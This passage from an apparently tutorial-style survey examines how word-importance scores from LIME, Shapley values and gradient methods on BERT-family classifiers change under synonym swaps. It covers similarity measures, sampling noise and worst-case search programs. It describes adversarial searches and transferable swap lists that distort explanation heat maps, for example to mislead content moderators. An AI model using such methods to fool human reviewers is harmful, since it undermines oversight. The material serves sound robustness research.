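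The tester next merges the scores of word pieces into one score per word. Suppose the original word is a single token with a score of 0.15, and the tokenizer splits its synonym into three pieces with scores of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.10. Summing the pieces gives 0.15, the same as the old score. Averaging them gives 0.05, a third of the old score, and taking the piece with the largest absolute value gives 0.30, twice the old score.

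Summing the scores of a word's pieces suits integrated gradients and Shapley values because it preserves the total that completeness requires. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives this reason for summing Shapley values. Summing suits gradient norms less well because they are never negative, so a word could get a high score just by having many pieces. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, averaged the pieces' scores, whereas Sinha and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Averaging and taking the largest value are both defensible, but a tester should check whether the conclusion changes with the other method.

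With occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, the tester can avoid the problem by deleting whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that, on word-based tasks, perturbation methods were much more reliable when they perturbed whole spoken words than when they scored short slices of sound and then merged the scores. Leaving the pieces unmerged is worse for a list of top words. In an example from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), two pieces of "deftly" take two of the top six places.

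Pairing the words is easy if each synonym takes the position of the word it replaces, as when "exasperating" replaced "tedious". Repeated words make it harder, because LIME for text often treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. "Lot" occurs three times in the heartburn text, and only one of these became "lots". The new list therefore has entries for both "lots" and "lot", and the entry for "lot" now covers two occurrences instead of three.

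In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking". "Thinking" then rose from fifth place to first, which they present as a successful manipulation of the scores. But LIME grouped both occurrences of "thinking" into one entry, which may explain part of the rise. Giving each position its own score avoids this problem.

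A paraphrase can add, drop and reorder words, so positions no longer match. The tester can pair words by meaning, by hand or with alignment software, but some words will have no counterpart. Reporting how many is important because comparing only the paired words leaves out the parts of the text that changed most. Comparing larger units is often simpler. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores whole conversation turns by how much they contributed to a chatbot's unsafe reply. Each turn still had an obvious counterpart after every user turn was paraphrased, and the mean rank correlation between the old and new turn scores was 0.419.

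Comparing only the sets of top words doesn't require pairing the words. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) measures stability by comparing the top ten words of similar documents. It leaves out stopwords such as "the" and "of" because some methods score many of them highly, which could inflate the overlap.

### Measures of similarity

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the scores before the swap and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ the scores after it, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ belong to paired words. In the heartburn example, four words had printed scores: "heartburn" (1.77, then 2.16), "eat" (0.59, then 0.33), "vomit" or "puked" (0.35, then 0.34) and "choking" (0.26, then 0.35). The common measures give the following results for these four words alone.

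| Measure | Result | Result if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1 |
| Jaccard index of the top 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.83 | 1 |
| L2 distance | 0.48 | 0 |
| Shift in location of mass | 0.94 positions | 0 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a rising straight line:

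$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. It is 0.98 here because "heartburn" has a far larger score than the other words in both lists and nearly determines the result by itself. The correlation also stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount. For example, the scores (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have a Pearson correlation of 1, although the last word counts for the label in the first list and against it in the second.

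The L2 distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2}$, does reflect such a shift, but it has no fixed upper limit and depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores doubled, the distance would be large even though a heat map with rescaled colours would look the same. Dividing each list by the sum of its absolute values solves both problems. The share of "heartburn" in the four words' total rose from 60% to 68%, and that of "eat" fell from 20% to 10%. The distance still doesn't show whether the order changed. Burger, Chen and Le give the example of (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2), which are 1.73 apart but rank the words identically.

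The Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks, it equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

"Eat" fell two places and "choking" rose two, so $\rho=1-48/60=0.20$. The Kendall correlation is the share of word pairs that kept their order minus the share that changed it. "Heartburn" stayed ahead of the other three words, whose order reversed completely. Three pairs kept their order and three changed it, so the Kendall correlation is 0.

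These two results make the change look drastic, but the new scores of the three lower words are nearly equal (0.33, 0.34 and 0.35), and a second run of LIME could easily reorder them. In a long text, most words score close to zero, and their arbitrary order can dominate a rank correlation. Rank correlation also gives the top words no extra weight, so swapping the first and second words lowers it exactly as much as swapping the last two.

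A rank correlation can also stay high when the scores change a lot. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studied a model that predicts a person's income from twelve facts, such as age and occupation, and rounded the ages before the model received them. With the coarsest rounding, the Shapley value for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did between two runs on the exact ages. However, the median Spearman correlation never fell below 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap was 1. The data were tabular, but word scores can also change a lot while staying in the same order. Ranking by absolute value, as Patel did, also misses changes of sign, so a word whose score goes from 0.5 to −0.5 keeps its rank.

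Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored words that the two lists have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

If both lists have the same length and the overlap is $o$, then $J=o/(2-o)$. A Jaccard index of 0.50 therefore means the lists share two thirds of their words, not half. Neither measure depends on the order within the lists. Both count a word as lost when it slips from place $k$ to place $k+1$, even if its score has hardly changed. A sensible $k$ depends on how many words people look at. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) uses 4, the average number of words people had highlighted in the sentence pairs of its dataset.

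Location of mass is the centre of mass that Sinha and colleagues calculated for the film review. With absolute values, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel, it is

$$C=\frac{\sum_i i\,|a_i|}{\sum_i|a_i|},$$

where $i$ is the word's position in the text. It went from 10.7 to 9.7 in the heartburn text, which has 28 words. This measure misses any change that balances out around the centre. In an example from Burger, Chen and Le, the scores (1, 0, 5, 0, 1) become (1.3, 1.2, 2, 1.2, 1.3). The middle word's share falls from 71% to 29%, but the location of mass stays at 3. Conversely, a paraphrase that moves a clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning shifts the location of mass even if every word keeps its score.

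Rank-biased overlap compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and gives the earlier comparisons more weight. Let $O_d$ be the top-$d$ overlap. For two lists of length $n$,

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n}p^{\,d-1}O_d+p^{\,n}O_n .$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. With $p=0.5$, the first comparison has half the weight and the second a quarter, while with $p=0.9$ the first has only a tenth. For the four heartburn words, the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which gives 0.83 with $p=0.5$. The measure drops more when the top words change than when the bottom ones do, and it works for lists that don't contain the same words. But it uses only the ranks, not the sizes of the scores, and the choice of $p$ can change the result considerably. Burger, Chen and Le set $p$ at 0.75 for long film reviews and 0.32 for tweets,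 so that 90% of the weight fell on the top five words of a review and 95% on the top two of a tweet.

No single measure covers the order, size and sign of the scores. Top-k overlap and the change in each word's share of the total together cover most of what a reader sees on a heat map. A rank correlation over all the words adds little for long texts, but it allows comparison with published studies, which often use one.

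### When a synonym counts as a lost word

All these measures need a rule for a top word that the test itself has replaced. Many studies compare the words as strings of letters, so a synonym counts as a different word. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, shows how much this matters with another patient's text. The patient reports feeling "really sick", has a rash all over the body and is "worried" about the cause. In the altered version the patient is "real sickly" and "alarmed". LIME ranked seven words in each version:

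| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The lists share four of their ten distinct words ("rash", "body", "feeling" and "over"), so the Jaccard index is 4/10 = 0.40. This suggests a serious change, although every word in the first list has a partner in the second, and "worried" and "sick" have partners at the same rank.

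Burger gives each synonym partial credit according to how close the two words are in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. Together the three pairs add about 2.4 points, which brings the index to 6.4/10 = 0.64. This is still low because the denominator counts "worried" and "alarmed" as two different words. Even full credit for all three pairs would only bring the index to 0.70. Burger mentions that each pair could instead be counted once in the denominator, which would give 6.4/7 = 0.91. That seems the fairest figure, since the two lists contain the same seven items apart from the synonyms.

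Pairing also changes the other measures. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved, without squaring. In Burger's version, each missing word counts as a move of half the list's length, here 3.5 places. The four shared words moved 5 places in all, and the three words replaced by synonyms count as missing and add 10.5. The largest possible total for seven words is 24, so the similarity is $1-15.5/24=0.35$. Treating each synonym as the word it replaced lowers the total to 8 and raises the similarity to 0.67. Burger's partial credit gives 0.59.

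The measure that Burger calls Kendall's tau counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words, unlike the Kendall correlation defined above. The lists differ at all seven ranks, so the similarity is 0. With the synonyms paired, the ordinary Kendall correlation is 0.52, because only 5 of the 21 pairs of words changed order. Burger's measure is extremely sensitive because moving the last word of a list to the top shifts every other word down one place and makes the similarity 0, although the other words are still in the same order.

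Burger tested the effect of partial credit on tweets averaging 11 words, which a classifier had labelled for gender bias, and on descriptions of symptoms averaging 29 words. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and the scores came from LIME. A search program replaced words with synonyms until the similarity of the scores fell below a threshold of 30, 40, 50 or 60%. If it got there, the attempt counted as a success. Burger then recalculated the similarity with partial credit and checked how many successes remained. Averaged over the four thresholds, the success rates were:

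| Measure | Tweets, synonyms count as lost | Tweets, partial credit | Symptoms, synonyms count as lost | Symptoms, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mismatched ranks ("Kendall") | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Nearly all the cases of instability found with the Jaccard index and the footrule disappear. The size of the drop depends on how synonyms are defined. When Burger used WordNet, a database that lists synonyms and so allows only full credit or none, the success rate for tweets fell only to 0.34 with the Jaccard index but to 0 with the footrule.

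Burger attributes the small effect on rank-biased overlap to the measure's own weighting. In the "really sick" example, rank-biased overlap is 0.39 with $p=0.5$. Full credit for all three synonyms would raise it only to 0.48, because half the weight falls on first place, where "body" has overtaken "rash". Burger's table lists 0.88 for the weighted version, so the published weighting must give more credit than simple pairing does. Even so, most of the successes under rank-biased overlap remained after that weighting was applied.

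Some low similarity scores seem to reflect real instability. In another altered version of the heartburn text, "indigestion" replaced the top word, "heartburn", but ranked only fifth. Partial credit for the synonym raises the Jaccard index from 0.50 to 0.62 because both words are on the lists. Rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ rises only from 0.16 to 0.17. This low figure seems right because the patient's main complaint dropped four places, and recognising the synonym makes the drop clearer. It's less certain that the scoring method caused the drop, since heartburn and indigestion are not quite the same symptom.

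The 0.01 does not show that LIME is stable on tweets. The search program was designed to lower the ordinary Jaccard index, which is easy to do by replacing a word on the list. Such a swap would lower the weighted index only slightly, so a search guided by that index would favor other swaps, such as ones that push unrelated words off the list. It might well find cases that the original search was not designed to find.

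The search also stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold. For tweets with a threshold of 40%, the successful cases ended at an average Jaccard index of 0.39, and partial credit raised this to 0.56. Because the search stopped there, we can learn little from these averages about how low the similarity could have gone. Burger argues that the results are, if anything, understated, because partial credit can only raise the similarity. That holds for the examples already found, but the bias is in the opposite direction for the method as a whole, since a new search could produce more successes. Burger estimates that repeating the search with the weighted measures would take more than a month on one graphics processor.

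The choice of measure greatly affected the results even without synonym credit. In Burger and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which used the same classifiers and a threshold of 50%, the success rate on symptom descriptions was 98% under the ordinary Jaccard index and 2% under a version that weights each word by its original importance score. In one example, the program altered a text about headaches until the two sets of scores were rated only 30% similar. However, "headaches" still ranked first, with its score changing from 2.80 to 3.06, and "sensitivity" still ranked second. Someone looking at the two heat maps would probably notice little difference.

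### How much the scores change without a substitution

LIME and the sampling methods for Shapley values have sampling noise, so their scores vary between runs on the same text. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a rejected credit application for which a second run, with the same model and data, showed different main reasons. Any test that compares one run before a synonym swap with one run after it therefore measures both the synonym's effect and the sampling noise.

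Burger, Chen and Le measured the noise before testing any synonyms. They kept the text and model the same and varied only the number of altered texts that LIME draws, from 1,000 to 7,000, comparing the results with those for the default of 5,000. The classifiers were BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. Mean similarity was 84% for symptom descriptions, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which average 230 tokens and have many more words for LIME to tell apart. A study that treats a similarity of 70% as evidence of instability would therefore count some film reviews as unstable even without any synonym substitution.

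Small samples make this worse. Sinha and colleagues used 500 altered texts per explanation, and Burger and colleagues argue that using so few greatly overstated LIME's instability under synonym swaps. When Burger and colleagues tested larger samples, the similarity levelled off, but long texts needed several thousand samples to reach that point.

The remedy is to run the method several times on each version of the text and report only the change beyond the noise. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which tests LIME on images of documents, measures the noise as the average Spearman correlation between all pairs of runs on the same input. For $R$ runs with score lists $\xi^{(1)},\dots,\xi^{(R)}$, this is

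$$W(x)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{1\le a<b\le R}\rho\big(\xi^{(a)}(x),\xi^{(b)}(x)\big).$$

Any other similarity measure can take the place of $\rho$. The tester also calculates $B(x,\tilde x)$, the average similarity between a run on the original text $x$ and a run on the altered text $\tilde x$. The change due to the synonym is then

$$\frac{W(x)+W(\tilde x)}{2}-B(x,\tilde x).$$

If the synonym has no effect, two runs on different versions are on average as similar as two runs on the same version, and the result is about zero. All runs have to use the same settings, including the number of samples. Averages and error margins should count each text as one observation, because twenty runs on one review are evidence about only that review.

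The published figures of Burger, Chen and Le allow a rough version of this calculation. They list the share of top words that stayed in the top group after a rerun with no change, after replacing words at random with similar ones, and after a targeted search for harmful synonyms. For DistilBERT the shares were:

| Texts | Top words compared | Rerun, same text | Random swaps | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
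| Film reviews | 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Tweets | 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On film reviews, random swaps changed the top five words no more than rerunning LIME did. The search removed 25% of the top five, but reruns alone removed 17%, so only about 8 percentage points are due to the synonyms. On tweets, the effect is clearly larger than the variation between reruns, at 17 to 18 points. This may be partly because tweets are short, and the rules allowed three replacements even in an eleven-word tweet.

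Patel shows that reruns can change the conclusion of a study. He tried six ways of rounding people's ages, and LIME's score for age changed at least slightly under all of them. The change was typically larger than the difference between two runs on the exact ages in only two of the six. Shapley values were much less noisy in this experiment, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.997 between two runs on the same data, compared with 0.944 for LIME. They changed by more than their own noise in all six cases.

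Patel used the same random draws for the rounded and exact versions but new draws for the reruns. Sharing the draws removes much of the sampling noise, so an effect smaller than the difference between reruns can still be real, though too small for a user to notice when comparing two single runs. A tester can do the same with text by deleting the same positions from both versions, if they have the same number of words. This method is more sensitive to small effects, but its results shouldn't be treated as equivalent to those from reruns with new draws. All the runs in the formula above use independent draws.

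Gradient scores, integrated gradients, occlusion and attention weights involve no sampling in their basic forms. A second run on the same text gives the same scores, apart from tiny rounding errors, so $W=1$ and any larger change comes from the swap. Such a change may still be unimportant, so a tester may want another way to judge its size.

One candidate is the change that results from retraining the model. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, data and training schedule, but different random starting values in the layers added on top of a pretrained model. They used four models, all BERT or close relatives, and four datasets, including film reviews and financial news. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on 88% to 98% of the texts. When they agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the quarter of the tokens with the highest importance scores.

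The average Jaccard index was 0.68 for gradient norms, 0.65 for Shapley values and 0.56 for integrated gradients. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would have an index of about 0.14, so the overlap is well above chance. But an index of 0.56 means that more than a quarter of the top tokens differ between two classifiers that most users would consider interchangeable. The lowest index was 0.35, for integrated gradients with RoBERTa on financial news.

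Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with one whose top layers still had their random starting values, so it was useless at the task. The average index was 0.69 for gradient norms, as high as between two trained classifiers, but fell to 0.29 for Shapley values. They trained at most the last two layers of the pretrained model, so all these classifiers shared most of their parameters. This is the likely reason for the high agreement in gradient norms, which seem to depend mainly on the shared part. High agreement between two lists of scores, including agreement after a synonym swap, therefore does not prove that the scores reflect what the classifier has learned.

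Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) found in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* that the effect of retraining depends heavily on the task. They trained RoBERTa 200 times with different random seeds and compared 100 versions of equal accuracy. They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network and involves no sampling, then correlated each version's scores with the average of the others. When the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the Pearson correlation was close to 1. When a random word replaced "James", no word in the text identified the second class, only the absence of "John", and the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

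Attention weights vary with training too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, across five training runs on film-review sentences, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order of importance. This result is preliminary because it rests on 59 pairs from ten sentences.

Variation from retraining should be reported alongside the result of a synonym test, not subtracted from it like sampling noise. The test compares two texts on one fixed model, so retraining cannot have caused the change in scores. But if retraining alone often changes which words rank first, a heat map describes one particular trained model, and its top word is weak evidence about how such classifiers handle the task. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separates variation due to training from variation due to scoring by using a separate random seed for each, so a tester can vary one seed while holding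 the other fixed.

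## Choosing synonyms and searching for the worst swap

Measuring how much importance scores change requires a second text to compare with the original. A tester can create one by replacing words with random synonyms, which shows how far an ordinary change of wording tends to move the scores. Alternatively, a program can try many synonyms and keep the ones that move the scores most while the predicted label stays the same. Most published studies of synonym swaps use this kind of worst-case search.

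A worst-case search can show that a harmful swap exists, but not how often a writer would happen to make it. The worst case matters most when the writer has something to gain from a misleading heat map. Burger and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a person checks posts that a classifier has flagged and the poster has chosen every word. On 300 tweets from a hate-speech dataset, their search lowered the top-2 overlap to 0.78. When writers have nothing to gain, the result for random swaps is closer to what users will see.

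### What makes a substitute fair

A fair substitute has the same meaning as the original word in that sentence, keeps the sentence grammatical and natural, and doesn't change the model's prediction. A program can check the prediction directly. For the other requirements, the studies rely on a source of candidate words and automatic filters.

The source of the synonyms makes a big difference. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) ran two search programs on the sentence "press the delete key", which a classifier had labelled negative. One program looked for similar words in a set of embeddings and replaced "press" with "newspaper". The other used a language model to fill in the blank and replaced "press" with "hit". The first program probably went wrong because "press" can also mean newspapers, and this kind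 of embedding gives a word the same numbers in every sentence.

WordNet lists the synonyms for each sense of a word separately, but programs often pool the lists. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits, but "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend", does not. They examined 26,600 swaps that a WordNet-based program had made in news items to change a classifier's label. Only 20% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75% used one for a wrong sense. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* gives an even clearer example, a swap that changed "last year's taxes" to "endure year's taxes".

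Studies of importance scores most often take candidate synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary word embeddings often place antonyms close together because people use them in similar contexts. Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The search program then takes the words nearest to the original, often 15 or 50, as candidates. Another source is masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden words. The program hides a word and takes the model's top predictions, which fit the sentence but may be unrelated to the hidden word.

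Chiang and Lee sorted the first 30 candidates from both sources, using words that a search program had replaced in news items. These are the average numbers of each kind:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| Masked language model | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

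This count is strict because only words in WordNet could qualify as synonyms. Nobody rated the words in the last column, and some may work well in a particular sentence. Still, a search for the most disruptive candidate has far more bad words than good ones to choose from, so its results depend heavily on the filters.

A part-of-speech filter lets only a verb replace a verb. It relies on a program to recognise "press" as a verb, and a mistake there may be how "newspaper" got through. Another filter requires the two words to be close in the embedding space. Chiang and Lee measured how well closeness separates right-sense synonyms from bad substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored 0.43, so a stricter threshold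 would discard real synonyms and keep ungrammatical forms. Words that are related but not synonymous can also be close. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025), a search replaced "knees" with "hips" in a description of a rash, and the swap passed every filter.

Sentence encoders are supposed to catch what the word filters miss. An encoder turns each version of the sentence into a list of numbers, and the program checks that the two lists are similar. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered this similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. With up to ten words replaced by random common words, the similarity was still roughly 0.80 or more, and programs often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. One of the searches that Ivankay and colleagues compared turned the headline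 "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" into "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", yet the two versions of that news item had a similarity of 0.90.

Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per news item to a wrong form, a widely used checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. Testers also measure fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model seems to be choosing between at each position. Predictable text has low perplexity. A rare but correct synonym raises perplexity too, so a high value suggests a bad swap but doesn't prove it.

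People can judge meaning better than any of these filters. *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a database that breaks word meanings into basic components. "Writer" consists of "human", "compile" and "literature", and "poet" and "author" became candidates to replace it because they share all three. Four postgraduates rated how well the altered texts preserved the meaning, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on short film reviews, the average was about 2.7 after one swap, 2.4 to 2.5 after two and 2.1 to 2.2 after three. These ratings support tests with a single swap much better than tests with several.

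### How the search works

Most programs use a greedy search, which changes one word at a time and never takes a change back:

1. Remove or blank out each word in turn, and rank the words by how much this changes the model's output or the importance scores.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect candidate substitutes for it.
3. Discard the candidates that fail the filters or change the predicted label.
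4. Compute importance scores for each remaining version of the text, and keep the version whose scores differ most from the original ones.
5. Go on to the next word, and stop when a set share of the words has changed.

The greedy method saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose that a sentence has 20 words, each word has 15 candidates and the program may replace four words. If the first four words it tries all yield a swap, the program computes scores for 60 altered versions. Trying every combination of four replacements would take

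$$\binom{20}{4}\,15^4\approx 245\text{ million}$$

versions. Even the short search is slow with LIME, which runs the model thousands of times for each version. Burger and colleagues needed an average of 565 seconds per film review with RoBERTa.

A greedy search can miss the worst combination, since two swaps that barely change the scores on their own may change them a lot together. It therefore tends to underestimate how far the permitted swaps can move the scores. Poor synonyms can make the scores look less stable than they are, because a swap that changes the meaning may rightly change the scores.

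With LIME, the search also selects for sampling noise. Suppose none of 60 candidates has any real effect, but the similarity to the original scores varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 60 similarities will typically be about 0.12 below the average, and the program will pick that candidate as the worst swap. The tester should therefore run LIME again on the chosen text, with new random draws, and report only the new result.

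### How much a search adds to random swaps

Sinha and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the first 500 sentences of the validation set of SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews. They took up to 50 candidates per word from counter-fitted embeddings and allowed the program to replace up to half of the words. One version of the search looked for the largest L2 distance between the old and new scores, and another for the largest shift in location of mass. For comparison, they also selected versions at random from the candidates that had passed the filters. These are the average rank correlations for integrated gradients on DistilBERT:

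| Words changed | Search by L2 distance | Search by location of mass | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The correlation would be 1 for an unchanged text. With up to 10% of the words changed, the search by L2 distance lowered it by 0.35, and random choice lowered it by 0.20. With 40–50% changed, the drops were 0.69 and 0.53, so random choice produced about three quarters of the drop that the search did. The search by location of mass did barely better than random choice, probably because scores can change order without moving the centre of mass.

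The search adds even less when measured by how much the highest-scoring half of the words overlaps before and after substitution. With 40–50% of the words changed, the overlap was 0.60 after the search by L2 distance and 0.62 after random choice. Two random halves would overlap by 0.50. The search's advantage over random choice was therefore mostly in changing the order of the words, and a user who only looks at which words stand out would hardly see the difference.

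The rows of the table are not quite comparable. A single swap changes 10% or less of a text only if the text has at least ten words, so the first row excludes shorter texts, while the later rows can include them. Sentence length may therefore explain part of the decline down the table. Sinha and colleagues also replaced negative correlations with zero before averaging, which slightly raised the low figures.

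Some of the change in scores may also be legitimate, since the search only had to preserve the label, not the model's confidence. DistilBERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 with no swaps to 0.82 with four. But a drop in confidence can't explain most of the change, because RoBERTa's scores also changed while its average confidence stayed at 0.98. Under the search by L2 distance, RoBERTa's rank correlation fell to 0.64 with up to 10% of words changed and to 0.42 with 40–50%, compared with 0.81 and 0.48 for random choice.

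Loss of fluency is harder to rule out. The average perplexity of the SST-2 sentences rose from 131 to about 286 in the versions that the search selected for DistilBERT, so the text became much less natural than the original. Sinha and colleagues present the result as a sign of good quality because the average over all candidates was even higher, at 353, but a reader would compare the altered sentence with the original. The average of 286 includes sentences with up to half of their words replaced, so single swaps probably did less harm.

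On news items, the search again lowered the correlation only slightly more than random choice did. With up to 10% of the words changed, the correlation for DistilBERT was 0.81 after the search and 0.86 after random choice. With 40–50% changed, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.56.

### Comparing scoring methods with a search

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, a 2022 preprint from the University of Massachusetts and IBM, reports in its summary that small changes largely disturbed the explanations for up to 86% of the samples. That figure is for misspellings, while the figure for synonyms was 67.1%, with an average of 1.6 words replaced per sentence. The tests used integrated gradients and RoBERTa on all 872 SST-2 validation sentences. A change counted as a success if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the word scores before and after it fell below a threshold.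 The preprint gives no result for random synonyms, so we can't tell how much of the 67.1% is due to the search.

Misspellings are also a different kind of test, because a tokenizer is likely to split a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces, and the model may then actually rely on other words. The program misspelled the word with the highest score, for example changing "astounding" to "astoumding". Changing the word's grammatical form was much less disruptive, with a success rate of 39.5%.

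Yang and colleagues compared five scoring methods on 500 correctly classified texts from each of two film-review datasets. One method that hasn't come up yet is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the resulting gradient scores. The following results are for BERT after a single swap:

| Method | Rank correlation, short reviews | Shared words in the top 5, short reviews | Rank correlation, longer reviews |
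|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion | 0.64 | 3.14 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 2.83 | 0.79 |

The order was the same for a BiLSTM, although the differences were smaller, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.81 on the short reviews. It also held when the candidates came from WordNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are more stable than gradient methods, but their table only partly supports this, since integrated gradients did better than occlusion. LIME's first place is more convincing, because it came first even though sampling noise lowers its correlations.

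However, each method was tested on a different altered text. According to the paper's introduction, replacing "fine" with "refined" in the sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting" changes the results of all the major methods, but the figure it cites shows this swap only for the plain gradient. The search chose "terrific" for occlusion and "gorgeous" for SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients it replaced two words, which gave "soccer behavior" and "good acting", and for LIME it replaced "movie" with "special", which changes the meaning of the sentence. The table compares each method's worst case, which is reasonable, but the results depend partly on the quality of the swaps. A tester who wants to know how the methods respond to the same change should also run all of them on the same altered texts.

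The first step of the search, choosing which word to replace, mattered a great deal when only one word could change. Replacing a random word instead of the one that most affected the output raised the correlation on short reviews from 0.48 to 0.62 for gradient times input, from 0.71 to 0.80 for integrated gradients, and from 0.80 to 0.84 for LIME.

### Swaps that carry over to other models

The broadest of these studies, by Ivankay and colleagues, introduced a search program called TextExplanationFooler. The study covers five datasets, from single sentences about films to news articles averaging 919 words, and six architectures: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, a convolutional network and two kinds of LSTM. The program took 15 candidates per word from counter-fitted embeddings and could replace up to 40% of the words. In every combination of dataset, model and scoring method, it lowered the correlation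 between the old and new scores much more than random synonyms did. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others for gradient scores or integrated gradients, so the problem is probably not specific to one model.

Attention weights were somewhat more stable in the transformers. Ivankay and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately and found that the weights in later layers tended to change more. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that each position in a later layer already contains information from the whole text, so a single swap affects every position.

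They also replaced each step of the search with random choice. Trying the words in a random order made the search only slightly weaker, but picking a random synonym for each word made it almost as weak as random swaps. The choice of word mattered much more in Yang and colleagues' result, probably because of the number of swaps allowed. A program that may replace only one word has to pick the right one, while a program that may replace 40% of them will eventually reach the important words. Ivankay and colleagues found that the order mattered less as the share of replaced words grew.

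They also tested the texts that the search had produced for one model and scoring method on other models and methods. These texts still lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did, in some cases by about 0.4 when a tenth of the words had changed. They lowered it less than a search aimed directly at the new combination did. Someone could therefore distort a heat map without knowing exactly which model and method produce it.

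Ivankay and colleagues also turned the most frequent swaps into fixed lists. They compiled the lists from half of the test texts and applied them to the other half without consulting any model. Correlations still fell more than with random synonyms. In the list for film reviews, the most common entry replaces "movie" with "cinematographic", and others replace "comedy" with "humorist" and "great" with "whopping". In the list for news, "oil" becomes "tar" and "new" becomes "nouvelle". A few entries are fair, such as "labourers" for "workers" or, at a stretch, "decent" for "good". Many of the others are odd or wrong, which may be another reason why the swaps carry over so well, since a word that doesn't belong in the sentence is likely to disturb any model.

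### Dividing by the change in the text

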